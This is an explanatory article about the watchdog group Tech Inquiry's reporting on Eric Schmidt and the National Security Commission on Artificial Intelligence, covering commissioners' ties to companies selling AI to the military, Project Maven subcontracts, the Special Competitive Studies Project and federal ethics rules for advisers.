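# Tech Inquiry's reporting on Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

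## The commission and the group that investigated it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a 15-member body that advised the US president and Congress on AI from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and several other members ran, worked for or invested in companies that sell AI. The commission advised the government to spend far more on AI. Tech Inquiry, a small watchdog group run by former Google researcher Jack Poulson, objected that people who stood to gain from that advice had helped to write it.

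A public adviser has a conflict of interest when the advice could affect the adviser's own financial interests, whether or not those interests influence the advice. A commissioner could have a conflict, declare it as the rules required and still give honest advice. Contracts, shareholdings and job titles can show that a conflict existed, but not that it changed a recommendation.

### What Congress asked for

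Congress set up the commission in 2018, in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. Congress told it to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence, according to the commission's slides, NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). This wording presupposed that the United States should advance AI and left the commission to work out how. The topics Congress listed, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*, included competitiveness, research funding, workforce training, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. Even a commission with no industry members would probably have recommended some increase in spending under those instructions, which makes it harder to trace the advice to the members'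 interests.

The law called for a first report by February 2019 and for the commission's work to end by October 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*, but the commissioners did not start until spring 2019. They delivered an initial report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two further quarterly memorandums, a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic, and the final report in March 2021. The commission closed in October 2021, after setting aside its last months to press for its recommendations to be implemented.

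The commission's final report came with draft legislation and draft executive orders so that Congress and the president could move quickly. By then, Congress had already put some of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Advisers who draft legislation have more influence than those who only offer opinions, so their private interests matter more.

NSCAI named transparency as one of its two guiding principles. It cited five public meetings, more than 700 pages of drafts and more than 2,500 pages of records that it had released. Some of that openness followed a lawsuit that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy organisation in Washington, filed in September 2019 after the commission refused its request for records. A federal court ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act, the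 law that lets anyone request government records, and in June 2020 that it also had to hold open meetings.

### Who sat on it

According to NSCAI's published membership list, six congressional committees nominated twelve of the commissioners, two each, and the defence and commerce secretaries nominated the other three.

| Member | Position | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (Republican), House intelligence committee |
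| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (Republican), House energy and commerce committee |
| Eric Horvitz | Technical fellow, Microsoft | Adam Smith (Democrat), House armed services committee |
| Andrew Moore | Google | James Mattis, defence secretary |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (Democrat), Senate intelligence committee |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary |
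| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures | Mac Thornberry (Republican), House armed services committee |
| William Mark | Vice president, SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, defence secretary |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate commerce committee |
| Steve Chien | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (Democrat), House intelligence committee |
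| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (Republican), Senate commerce committee |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (Republican), Senate intelligence committee |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defence | Jack Reed (Democrat), Senate armed services committee |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defence for acquisition | Jim Inhofe (Republican), Senate armed services committee |
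| Mignon Clyburn | Former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Frank Pallone (Democrat), House energy and commerce committee |

The commissioners' jobs were public knowledge, and Inside Defense opened its story on the appointments with the executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It also reported that Senator Warner had made a late change, withdrawing his first choice, Senator Martin Heinrich, and appointing Darby, whose organisation, In-Q-Tel, is a non-profit firm that backs start-ups on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Both parties knowingly chose people from industry, and an ordinary explanation is that private companies were doing much of the leading work on AI. The commissioners also reached consensus on the final report, so the members from universities and the NASA laboratory agreed to the same text as the executives. For these reasons, the members' employers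 are the least contested part of the story. Their private holdings were much harder for the public to see.

Schmidt's affiliation on the list is Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation he founded with his wife, Wendy. In June 2018, shortly before Congress created the commission, Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that he sat on both the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon board that advises the defence secretary on technology. Google was then working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, a programme that applies AI to drone footage. Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board until 2020, so he led it and the commission at the same time for more than a year. He was also investing in technology companies, at least one of which sold AI to the military.

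### Tech Inquiry

The Intercept (2018) reported that Poulson had worked on the accuracy of Google's search systems since May 2016 and resigned after learning of Dragonfly, a search app for China that would have removed material the Chinese government considers sensitive. His last day was 31 August 2018. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project before the press exposed it, and Poulson believed he was one of about five who quit because of it.

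He had kept quiet about Project Maven a few months earlier, when thousands of his colleagues protested. He explained in The American Prospect that a Pentagon research agency had partly funded his university work, so complaining would have seemed hypocritical. After he resigned over Dragonfly, he was invited to closed meetings with senior Pentagon and intelligence officials, who wanted to hear from a tech worker opposed to building weapons. One official called his pleas for human rights "idealism", and later joined the board of an AI defence contractor.

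Those meetings led Poulson to the commission. He told the interviewer Lucas Maaser that the officials cared less about human rights than about keeping the military close to US technology companies. He began to notice how many bodies managed that relationship, including the Defense Innovation Board, In-Q-Tel and the commission, and how little documentation there was of their ties to the companies. He started filing requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

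The fullest account of Tech Inquiry is a *Fast Company* profile, which ACRE, a campaign organisation that has used the group's data, reposted on its site. Poulson started Tech Inquiry in summer 2019 with four others: Irene Knapp and Laura Nolan, who had also been dissidents at Google; the anti-surveillance advocate Liz O'Sullivan; and the technology consultant Shauna Gordon-McKeon. Until late 2021 everyone worked unpaid, Poulson full time. The most common source of money was individuals giving $50 a month. Tech Inquiry turned down money from corporations and the foundations of technology billionaires, and had only just taken on a paid project, for the union federation UNI Global, that might cover a part-time salary. LittleSis, a database of ties between organisations, also lists The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, as a donor.

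This kept the group clear of the industry's money but did not make it neutral. Nolan had left Google over Maven, and O'Sullivan had left the AI company Clarifai over its work on drone surveillance. Counting Poulson and Knapp, four of the five founders had personal histories with firms that Tech Inquiry went on to study. The group's members favour restrictions on military technology. Poulson acknowledges its origins in advocacy, saying, "I don't think you can ever really fully shake that as an organization." He added that he now tries to state facts without commentary. The better safeguard is that much of the group's work rests on government records, which readers can look up.

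Poulson described the routine to Maaser as "fairly mechanical". He searches new government contracts for terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition", looks up the suppliers he does not recognise, and maps their parent companies, subsidiaries and investors. He had built recommendation systems at Google, and Tech Inquiry uses such a system to suggest companies similar to those a researcher already knows. When a contract looks interesting, he requests the full document. By his account in The American Prospect, this takes about a year and many follow-up calls, and roughly half the time he gets a heavily redacted copy. He has also sat in on Amazon's sales webinars for intelligence agencies. The project now covers contracts in more than 30 countries and links them, where it can, to leaked diplomatic cables, according to the Disruption Network Institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance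 Industry*.

One such request produced a statement of work in which a reseller, Thundercat Technology, undertook to use Google's AI to process thermal images from surveillance towers on the US border. Data Center Dynamics reported that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, denied that Google was working on immigration enforcement at the border and said the border agency had confirmed this. A statement of work is good evidence of what a supplier planned, but it doesn't by itself establish whether the supplier carried out the plan.

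Tech Inquiry is separate from the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a similarly named watchdog that has also investigated Schmidt and is run by the non-profit Campaign for Accountability. Tech Inquiry is also separate from EPIC, which brought the lawsuit over the commission's records and meetings.

### The Project Maven contracts

Microsoft and Amazon, which each had a senior figure on the commission, both appear in Tech Inquiry's September 2021 study of military contracts, *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021). Poulson set out to identify the companies behind Project Maven. Technology companies often work for the Pentagon through an intermediary, a "prime" contractor that signs with the government and pays others to do part of the work. A search of prime contracts for "Microsoft" would miss those payments. An earlier Tech Inquiry study had covered only prime contracts,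 but for this one Poulson added the subcontracts that the government publishes on its spending website, each with an amount and a short description.

The Pentagon had already confirmed that Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Poulson looked for other ECS contracts with subcontract descriptions that mentioned Maven, and found three, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. Under one of them, for example, the description of a $1 million subcontract named Project Maven. Another subcontract under the same contract, worth $12.4 million and awarded to Microsoft for video analysis software, gave the contract's code name as Pavement. Poulson then added up what each company had received across all three contracts.

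Microsoft ranked first among the subcontractors, with $31.6 million between July 2019 and October 2020. Amazon Web Services ranked fourth, with $19.2 million between February and October 2020. Horvitz and Jassy served on the commission throughout both periods. Rebellion Defense, a start-up backed by Schmidt, was further down the list and received $1.3 million between January and March 2021, while the commission was finishing its final report. SRI International, Mark's employer, received $950,000. Poulson added in a footnote that Work sat on the advisory board of another subcontractor, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. *Forbes* first reported the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, drawing on a draft of the study, and Data Center Dynamics credited Poulson with the discovery.

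These figures are solid evidence that commissioners' employers were selling AI to the military while the commission was advising on military AI, but they provide little evidence about the advice itself. Kubera began in September 2018, months before the commission started work, and $31.6 million is a trivial sum for Microsoft, though $1.3 million is less trivial for a start-up. Not all of the money was for drone surveillance. Amazon's total includes a forecasting system for the humanitarian response to COVID-19, and Avalanche's connection to Maven is based on a subcontract for a Coast Guard search-and-rescue system.

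The count is probably too low in other respects. It does not include Google, despite the Pentagon's confirmation; Poulson suspected that Google's work was either undisclosed or hidden behind a reseller. Some of the largest deals never enter the public database. In late 2020 the CIA awarded a cloud-computing contract with a ceiling in the billions of dollars to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. The recipients included all four big technology companies with a representative on the commission. The government withheld the award from its procurement records, so the public knows of it from the press.

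The Maven totals have also become harder to check. Poulson later reported that the US government had erased all record of Pavement, a $142 million contract, and of a related $52 million contract. Tech Inquiry published its software and data with the 2021 study, and that copy may now be the easiest place to look.

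## What Tech Inquiry reported and argued

Poulson was publicly criticising the commission six months before the Maven study came out. He first objected to its membership, and much of what he has since published about Schmidt covers the private organisations that the same group of people later set up or joined.

### The criticism of March 2021

The commission sent its final report to Congress on 1 March 2021. *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise* (O'Brien, 2021), an Associated Press story also carried by Japan Today, covered the report that day and included criticism from Poulson. He said the commission lacked human rights groups and rank-and-file technologists. Without them, he argued, the members could more easily present AI policy as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism, with China as the opponent, and could avoid harder subjects such as the use of AI on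 the US-Mexico border.

He also suggested why executives would prefer it that way. They are officially appointed because they understand the technology, he said, but they also have to act in their companies' interests, and they "don't want significant regulation or antitrust enforcement." If the great danger is that China overtakes the United States, large American technology companies become national assets, and regulating them or breaking them up starts to look like a favour to China. Schmidt has made a similar argument. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile for the magazine The Wire China, cited an interview in which Schmidt called antitrust a domestic issue and said the real issue was competing with China and winning.

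The membership list supports Poulson's point about human rights groups, since none of the fifteen commissioners came from one. His point about the framing is also well supported. Congress had not named China in the commission's instructions, yet Northrop reported that the final report mentioned China more than 600 times. Some outside specialists thought the framing was wrong. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told Northrop that people had an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities and that the United States had a lasting lead. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, saw a contradiction in condemning what China does with AI while claiming to be in a race with it, because competitors in a race have the same goal.

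It is harder to show that the membership caused the framing. Congress had asked for advice on national security, several commissioners came from the Pentagon or the intelligence world, and China had declared its own ambition to lead in AI, so a commission of retired generals might have written much the same report. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, responded to critics by saying that the competition was ultimately about values and noting that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use.

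The commission did more on civil liberties than Poulson's remarks suggest. It called for "wise restraints" on tools such as facial recognition and asked Congress to require federal agencies to assess the human rights effects of new AI systems used on Americans. The American Civil Liberties Union called the recommendations useful but wanted civil rights protections in place before agencies deployed AI widely. The commission proposed no binding limits on surveillance. Assessments limited to systems used on Americans would also miss many of the people whom border surveillance towers, Poulson's example, are meant to detect.

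According to the same Associated Press story, the commissioners from Google and Microsoft approved the final report but abstained from its section on government partnerships with the private sector. This partly addresses Poulson's criticism. O'Brien gave no reason for the abstentions, but they look like an attempt to manage the conflict Poulson had in mind. However, O'Brien mentioned no abstention by the heads of Oracle or Amazon's cloud business, which had competed with Google and Microsoft for federal cloud contracts.

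### The commission's private successor

Within days of the commission's closure in October 2021, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private think tank that would carry on its work. He took the idea from a project that Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller had run in the 1950s in response to the Cold War. Northrop reported that about a dozen of the commission's staff moved to SCSP, including Bajraktari, who again ran the organisation while Schmidt chaired it. Its advisers included Robert Work, who had been the commission's vice chair, and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission. When Schmidt testified to a House committee in May 2023, he listed SCSP's legal status as a charity on his disclosure form (Schmidt (2023), in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*). Tech Inquiry saw the think tank as the commission under another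 name, and EPIC has similarly called it a privatised version of the commission.

In June 2022, Northrop asked Poulson about this movement of people between government and industry. He told her he kept hearing people argue that the "revolving door", long a term of criticism, was a good thing, but he had never heard how anyone proposed to deal with the resulting conflicts of interest.

In Northrop's article, a spokesperson for SCSP said that Schmidt and his fellow commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts, and would withdraw from a discussion if they thought they had a conflict of interest. The spokesperson added that Congress and the executive branch, which make the decisions, are responsible for hearing all sides. Schmidt's own spokesperson complained that critics attack successful executives who volunteer their time and follow the conflict-of-interest rules.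 Northrop found no evidence that the government gave special treatment to companies in which Schmidt had invested.

Withdrawing from discussions is a sensible rule when a committee is choosing between suppliers, but it is much less effective when the committee is deciding whether the government should spend more on AI in general. The commission recommended $8 billion a year for defence research on AI and $32 billion a year for non-defence research, and a commissioner could support both figures without mentioning a company. Poulson's question about how to mitigate the conflict is still fair for this kind of advice.

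### The recording of February 2023

America's Frontier Fund (AFF) is a technology investment fund led by Gilman Louie, another former commissioner. The Tech Transparency Project, not Tech Inquiry, brought the fund to public attention. Its report *Working the Refs* described Schmidt as quietly building a vehicle that would blend public and private money and might let him steer taxpayers' funds towards his own investments.

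Tech Inquiry contributed a recording from a technology finance symposium that Poulson attended on 1 February 2023 at the Manhattan offices of Silicon Valley Bank. According to Poulson, a man who gave his name as "Tom" had come in place of Jordan Blashek, AFF's president and chief operating officer. After the panel discussion, "Tom" talked to a group of attendees about the fund's strategy, and Poulson later published the audio. The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* gave the recording its widest known coverage, and Transcend, a peace-studies site, republished the article on 13 February.

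The man said that if "the China-Taiwan situation" happened, "some of our investments will 10x, like overnight". He was talking about "choke points", small parts of a supply chain that much larger industries cannot do without. Computer chips and rare earth minerals are the usual examples. He would not name the company he had in mind, but he described a critical component with a total market value of $200 million on which a $50 billion market depends.

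The gap between those two numbers explains the tenfold claim. For every dollar of the component, $250 of other business relies on it. Suppose that only China makes the part and a war in the Pacific cuts off the supply. Manufacturers would then pay many times the old price for a substitute, because going without would cost them far more. If the component's market grew tenfold, to $2 billion, it would still come to only 4 per cent of the business that depends on it. An investor who already owned a producer outside China would collect the increase. "Tom" didn't spell out that last step, but the bet makes little sense without it. (He said "market cap", which normally means the value of companies' shares and not their sales, so the ratio is rough.)

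Louie's role as AFF's chief executive is central to Tech Inquiry's argument. While he held that job, he also sat on President Biden's Intelligence Advisory Board and the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board. AFF led a White House-sponsored network of investors from the United States, Australia, India and Japan, and it had asked lawmakers for $1 billion. Louie had a conflict of interest because he advised the government on foreign crises while running a fund that, if "Tom" was right, would make a great deal of money from one.

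The recording is weaker evidence of what AFF as an organisation thought or planned. The Intercept identified the speaker only by the first name he gave, and the fund did not respond to its request for comment. He was standing in for the president, which suggests that he worked for AFF or knew it well. But he was chatting after a panel, and people at investment events tend to talk up their holdings. He may have described the portfolio accurately or repeated a sales pitch. Without a company name, nobody outside the fund can check the example.

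An investor can also profit from a crisis without wanting one. A government worried about Taiwan would want somebody to build a second source of critical components before a war. An investor who did so would make money if the war came, but the new supply could limit the damage to everyone else. The Intercept acknowledged that AFF was surely not the only venture fund that stood to gain, and based its argument on the fund's closeness to government.

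Schmidt's connection to AFF is looser than Louie's. The Intercept wrote that AFF began "with support from" Schmidt and the investor Peter Thiel, and that Blashek had previously been an executive at Schmidt's philanthropic fund. An AFF spokesperson had told Northrop in 2022 that the two men had provided initial charitable grants, did not sit on the board and had "no role in investment decisions". A charitable grant does not give the donor a share of the fund, so a tenfold rise in the value of its investments would not by itself make Schmidt richer.

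Poulson later described the relationship in stronger terms, writing in December 2023 that Schmidt had "invested" in a company whose very purpose was to make money if the United States and China went to war. He cited audio recordings as evidence. The remarks that The Intercept quoted from the February event support neither claim, because they concern some of AFF's investments rather than the purpose of the whole fund, and they don't mention Schmidt. The spokesperson's account could be incomplete, since it came from the fund itself and covered only the initial money. But on the published evidence "supported" is the accurate word, and it is a pity that Poulson did not use it, given how careful his work on contracts is about who paid whom.

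### Watchdogs and their donors

A month after the symposium, *How Watchdogs are Silenced* (Poulson, 2023) described a campaign by people at SCSP for a new US intelligence agency. The agency would specialise in "open source" intelligence, meaning information that anyone can find or buy, and be modelled on Bellingcat, a non-profit known for investigating Russian operations with online photographs and satellite images. Peter Mattis, SCSP's intelligence director, argued for such an agency in an opinion article. Amy Zegart, who advised SCSP and was on the board of a company that makes military drones, made the case on the think tank's podcast.

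Poulson objected partly to the innocent sound of "open source". He wrote that in practice the work regularly involves large-scale facial recognition, social media surveillance and, in many cases, phone-location data that people never agreed to share. He also feared that the new agency would blur the lines between technology companies, investigative non-profits and the intelligence services. His evidence for SCSP's role is public and easy to check. It shows that people connected to SCSP were lobbying for a policy and that one of them had a defence company's interests to consider, but Poulson did not show that the drone maker would gain from the agency.

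In most of the report, Poulson asked how board seats, friendships and donations turn organisations critical of surveillance companies into their partners, or keep them quiet. One of his cases concerns EPIC, which had sued the commission. In March 2019 EPIC received $1 million in cryptocurrency issued by Ripple Labs, whose chairman, Chris Larsen, had long been on EPIC's board. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, refused to tell Poulson whether Larsen was the donor, saying that EPIC protects its donors' privacy and does not accept corporate sponsorship.

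EPIC campaigns for openness, so keeping a gift of that size anonymous is awkward. But the gift did not stop it from suing the commission, a body full of technology executives, six months after the money arrived. Poulson's evidence shows that EPIC kept a donor's identity secret, but not whether the donor got anything for the money.

Poulson applied the same test to Tech Inquiry. Its largest source of income ever was a year-long contract, worth about $50,000, to map governments' purchases of cloud computing. The client was an international affiliate of the Communications Workers of America, a US union. Tech Inquiry concluded that Microsoft received significantly more from governments than Amazon did. In June 2022 the union had signed an agreement with Microsoft that the company would stay neutral when its workers organised. Poulson wrote that the affiliate then demanded that Tech Inquiry remove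 all discussion of Microsoft or conceal who had paid for the work. The affiliate publicly denied asking for the removal. Poulson replied that he had hours of audio recordings to back up his account.

Poulson disclosed a second case that was even closer to what Tech Inquiry had criticised in the commissioners. Liz O'Sullivan, a former member of Tech Inquiry's board, went on to co-found Arthur AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon's AI centre. By March 2023 she was also a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Poulson deserves credit for publishing this when, as he noted, no journalist had asked him about it. The case also shows how hard it is to find people who know AI well and have no stake in it, even among the industry's critics.

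### The leaked workshop paper

In late 2023 SCSP held a workshop on how intelligence analysts might work with AI. Its partner was the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives money from the Australian military. SCSP announced the collaboration in early December. The same day, in his newsletter article *Leaked details of new collaboration between U.S. and Australian intelligence*, Poulson published the contents of a confidential working paper for the event. SCSP did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

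The confirmed US government participants on the leaked list included the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani; its director of AI, Lakshmi Raman; and two officials from the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. Four officials were from Australia's Office of National Intelligence, and one of them had previously worked at ASPI. The AI company Groq was sending its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and Anthropic was sending its head of geopolitics and security, Michael Sellitto. Poulson pointed out that Schmidt had invested in Anthropic in 2021. The list also included people from Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. C4ADS, a security think tank where the commissioner Chris Darby had once been a senior fellow, also had people on the list.

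The agenda included an hour-long session in which the CIA's technology chief would talk with executives from the AI companies about "quick-wins, future opportunities, and obstacles" in using AI for intelligence analysis. Poulson objected that taxpayer-funded officials were privately discussing a matter of obvious public interest at an event run by a billionaire who had investments in the field and "seemingly no checks on his conflicts of interest".

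The working paper was a plan, so it is better evidence of whom SCSP invited than of what anybody said. It listed OpenAI's representative as unconfirmed, although Poulson described OpenAI as one of the companies taking part. Private meetings between officials and suppliers are routine, and an agency that wants to use AI has to talk to the people who build it. Poulson did not claim that anyone at the workshop awarded a contract or broke a rule.

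His stronger point is that Schmidt and Bajraktari could lead similar work at SCSP, with some of the same staff and many of the same kinds of guests, and the public would have no right to see the minutes. The openness rules that EPIC enforced in court applied to the commission because it was a federal body, and they do not apply to a private organisation. Poulson thought this lack of access mattered because the commission had achieved so much, and he recalled that Schmidt had claimed credit for the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises US semiconductor production.

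This is the best argument in Tech Inquiry's later work, and it holds even if everyone at the workshop behaved impeccably, but it needs qualifying. According to EPIC, the commission itself made its decisions largely in secret for its first year and opened none of its full or working-group meetings to the public. SCSP also has no official standing. Congress never told it to draft laws, and officials can ignore it as they can any other think tank. The public can still ask government agencies for their records of meetings with SCSP, although intelligence agencies can withhold a great deal.

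The workshop article appears to be Poulson's last substantial piece on Schmidt. According to the Disruption Network Institute, his wider research focuses particularly on phone-location tracking, facial recognition and the subcontractors behind Pentagon programmes. SCSP has since become more visible. Goldman (2025), reporting for Fortune from the think tank's AI+ Expo in Washington in June 2025, found technology executives, uniformed Army officers and politicians crowding a convention centre, with Schmidt "at the center of it all". The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at a summit on AI and intelligence, according to SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence* page. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* reported that the CIA was already managing more than 300 AI projects. SCSP chose to publish those remarks, though it could legally have kept them private, like the paper that reached Poulson.

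## What the members owned and what they disclosed

Tech Inquiry traced contracts held by the commissioners' employers. Most of what the public knows about the commissioners' own investments came from CNBC, The Intercept and the Tech Transparency Project. Their findings leave little doubt that Schmidt had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since he was advising on public funding for an industry in which he owned stakes. People dispute whether it was enough for him to declare those stakes only to the government.

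### Schmidt's AI investments

CNBC published the best-known investigation in October 2022, a year after the commission closed. Its reporter, Eamon Javers, used databases that track investments in private companies and counted more than 50 investments that Schmidt and entities connected to him made in AI companies while he was chairman. Five months after his appointment, Schmidt personally invested in one of these companies, Beacon, which uses AI in software for companies that ship freight.

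The total combines different kinds of stake. Investors in a venture capital fund usually leave the choice of companies to the fund's managers, so Schmidt may have played no part in many of these deals, though he would still gain if the companies did well. A count of deals also does not show their size. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* relayed a similar figure, at least 57 AI companies backed by Schmidt's funds or funds in which he had a stake, but did not specify the period.

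Beacon is a fairly weak example of a conflict, because freight software has little to do with military AI. A week after CNBC's story, Kate Kaye of the technology news site Protocol reported on investments much closer to the commission's subject. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) summarised both stories in a letter to the defence secretary. According to Protocol, Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies that won multimillion-dollar federal contracts, and some of the investments and awards came while he was chairman. One of these companies, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in that period. Another was Rebellion Defense, which also appears in Poulson's Maven study. The Air Force selected it to receive up to $950 million, a ceiling rather than a payment, for a system that passes battlefield data to troops. Protocol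 estimated that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies altogether.

Poulson's article on the leaked workshop paper brought up Schmidt's investment in Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) named Schmidt among the investors. The commission had delivered its final report almost three months earlier, so the investment is poor evidence of a motive for anything in the report. But Schmidt was still chairman, and his financial interest in the outcome grew while the commission was spending its last months pressing the government to adopt its recommendations.

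### The Hillhouse investment and the trip to China

Schmidt also had a financial connection to the Chinese AI industry that the commission was warning about. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, published in April 2024, reported that a non-profit fund controlled by Schmidt and his wife had invested nearly $17 million in Gaoling Feeder Ltd in 2019. Gaoling passed investors' money on to a larger fund belonging to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The larger fund held shares in Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI. Hillhouse had also launched a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and led an investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition the Chinese police use. The Tech Transparency Project did not show that any of Schmidt's money reached Yitu.

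This investment would, if anything, have given Schmidt a reason to play down the Chinese threat, whereas the usual accusation is that he talked it up to benefit his own holdings. The commission's final report stressed the threat, and described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" when explaining what the West was up against. The money also belonged to a non-profit, so any profit would go to the non-profit and not directly to Schmidt. His position still looks inconsistent, because the Special Competitive Studies Project, his private successor to the commission, is a programme of the same non-profit. Returns from Chinese AI companies may therefore be helping to pay for the project's warnings about Chinese AI.

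The watchdog found the investment in tax filings, which American charities have to make public. Schmidt's personal investments left no equivalent record, so CNBC had to piece them together from commercial databases.

The same report included emails that the Tech Transparency Project had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In September 2019 a Schmidt Futures employee wrote to the commission's director of research and analysis, copying the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. The employee asked about people Schmidt might meet on AI "in a personal capacity" during a trip to China that November. The research director was "happy to help out". The employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. Schmidt later met several people with ties to Chinese AI, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China.

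Federal ethics rules bar advisers like Schmidt from asking subordinates to spend official time on anything but official duties. The watchdog pointed out that using commission staff for a private trip could have broken this rule. The emails do not settle whether that happened, because the government redacted the names of the people who received the tasks and the emails do not show what the staff recommended. Meeting leading figures in Chinese AI could also have helped the commission, which was studying the subject, although the words "in a personal capacity" weaken that defence. The Special Competitive Studies Project declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

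### Chris Darby's investment vehicle

Like Schmidt, the commissioner Chris Darby had private business close to the government's. The Intercept (2022) reported that Darby, the chief executive of In-Q-Tel, was also chairman of Chain Bridge I, a "blank check" company that was seeking to raise $200 million. Such a company sells shares to the public before it has any business of its own, then uses the money to buy a private company. Its founders get their shares free or at a deep discount, so they can profit even when the share price falls. An investment group led by Darby, In-Q-Tel's president Stephen Bowsher and the investor Michael Rolnick held the largest stake in Chain Bridge I, at 16.21 per cent.

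Chain Bridge I told investors it wanted to buy a national security technology company "poised to benefit from billions of dollars in defense spending in the near-term". It presented its board, which included a former deputy director of the CIA, as a competitive advantage. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called the venture "the revolving door on steroids".

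In-Q-Tel replied that its trustees had assessed and approved Darby's role in advance, as an activity separate from In-Q-Tel, and had set conditions to address potential conflicts of interest. It said the trustees continued to review the role. This answer is more specific than what the Pentagon has told Schmidt's critics, though In-Q-Tel did not publish the conditions.

This is weak evidence about the commission because Chain Bridge I filed to go public in November 2021, the month after the commission closed. Darby may well have been planning it earlier, since such companies take time to set up, but The Intercept did not report that he was. The more obvious conflict is with his job at In-Q-Tel, where he was choosing start-ups to back on behalf of intelligence agencies. Tech Inquiry was not credited in the story, which Radio Free's *As the SEC Cracks Down on Shady SPACs, CIA Officials Get In*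 (2022) attributed to the Intercept reporter Lee Fang.

### The ethics rules and the defence

The commissioners were special government employees, a legal category for people who advise the government part-time or for a limited period while keeping their outside jobs. The Pentagon requires such advisers to report their financial interests confidentially and to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that might affect those interests. An adviser who takes part in such a matter anyway commits a crime if it affects their own finances, and can be imprisoned for up to five years.

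In ethics law, a "particular matter" generally means a decision that concerns identifiable parties or a fairly narrow group, such as the award of a contract. A recommendation that the government spend more on AI research would help hundreds of companies at once, and a direct and predictable effect on any one of them would be hard to prove. Schmidt could therefore hold stakes in dozens of AI companies and still lawfully sign the final report. Special government employees also face looser rules than full-time officials in other ways. Warren (2023) explained in a July letter about a different Pentagon office that they can keep their outside income, and that the law does not always stop them from lobbying federal agencies for other clients.

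Schmidt's defenders can make a good case from these rules. Congress wanted industry expertise, and Schmidt filed the disclosure the law required. Warren herself acknowledged that he had told the government about Beacon. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or law. Defenders of confidentiality can also argue that some well-qualified people would refuse a temporary advisory post if they had to publish everything they owned.

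This answers the charge that Schmidt hid his investments from the government. But confidential disclosure lets an ethics official decide whether an adviser may take part, without giving anyone else the information to judge how much weight the advice deserves. A member of Congress who knew that the chairman was buying into AI companies might have wanted a second opinion on how much public money AI needed. The public also can't check whether the ethics official did the job properly.

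### Warren's questions to the Pentagon

In her letter of 13 December 2022, Warren asked Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, whether the Pentagon had known about Beacon while Schmidt was chairman and, if so, whether it had advised him to sell the investment or stay out of related discussions. She also asked whether it had received any disclosure of Innovation Endeavors' investments in defence contractors, and whether any member of either of Schmidt's boards had received a waiver from the ethics rules or been asked to sell anything.

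Warren was right to ask about waivers and withdrawals. A waiver would show that an official had considered a conflict and accepted it, and a record of withdrawals would show that the safeguards had some effect. She gave the Pentagon until 17 January 2023 to reply, but no reply appears to be public.

Her letter claims more than her evidence supports in places. She wrote that press reports indicated the Pentagon might not have followed the conflict-of-interest rules for advisory committees. The reports she described show that Schmidt had investments the public didn't know about at the time, but not that the Pentagon skipped a review.

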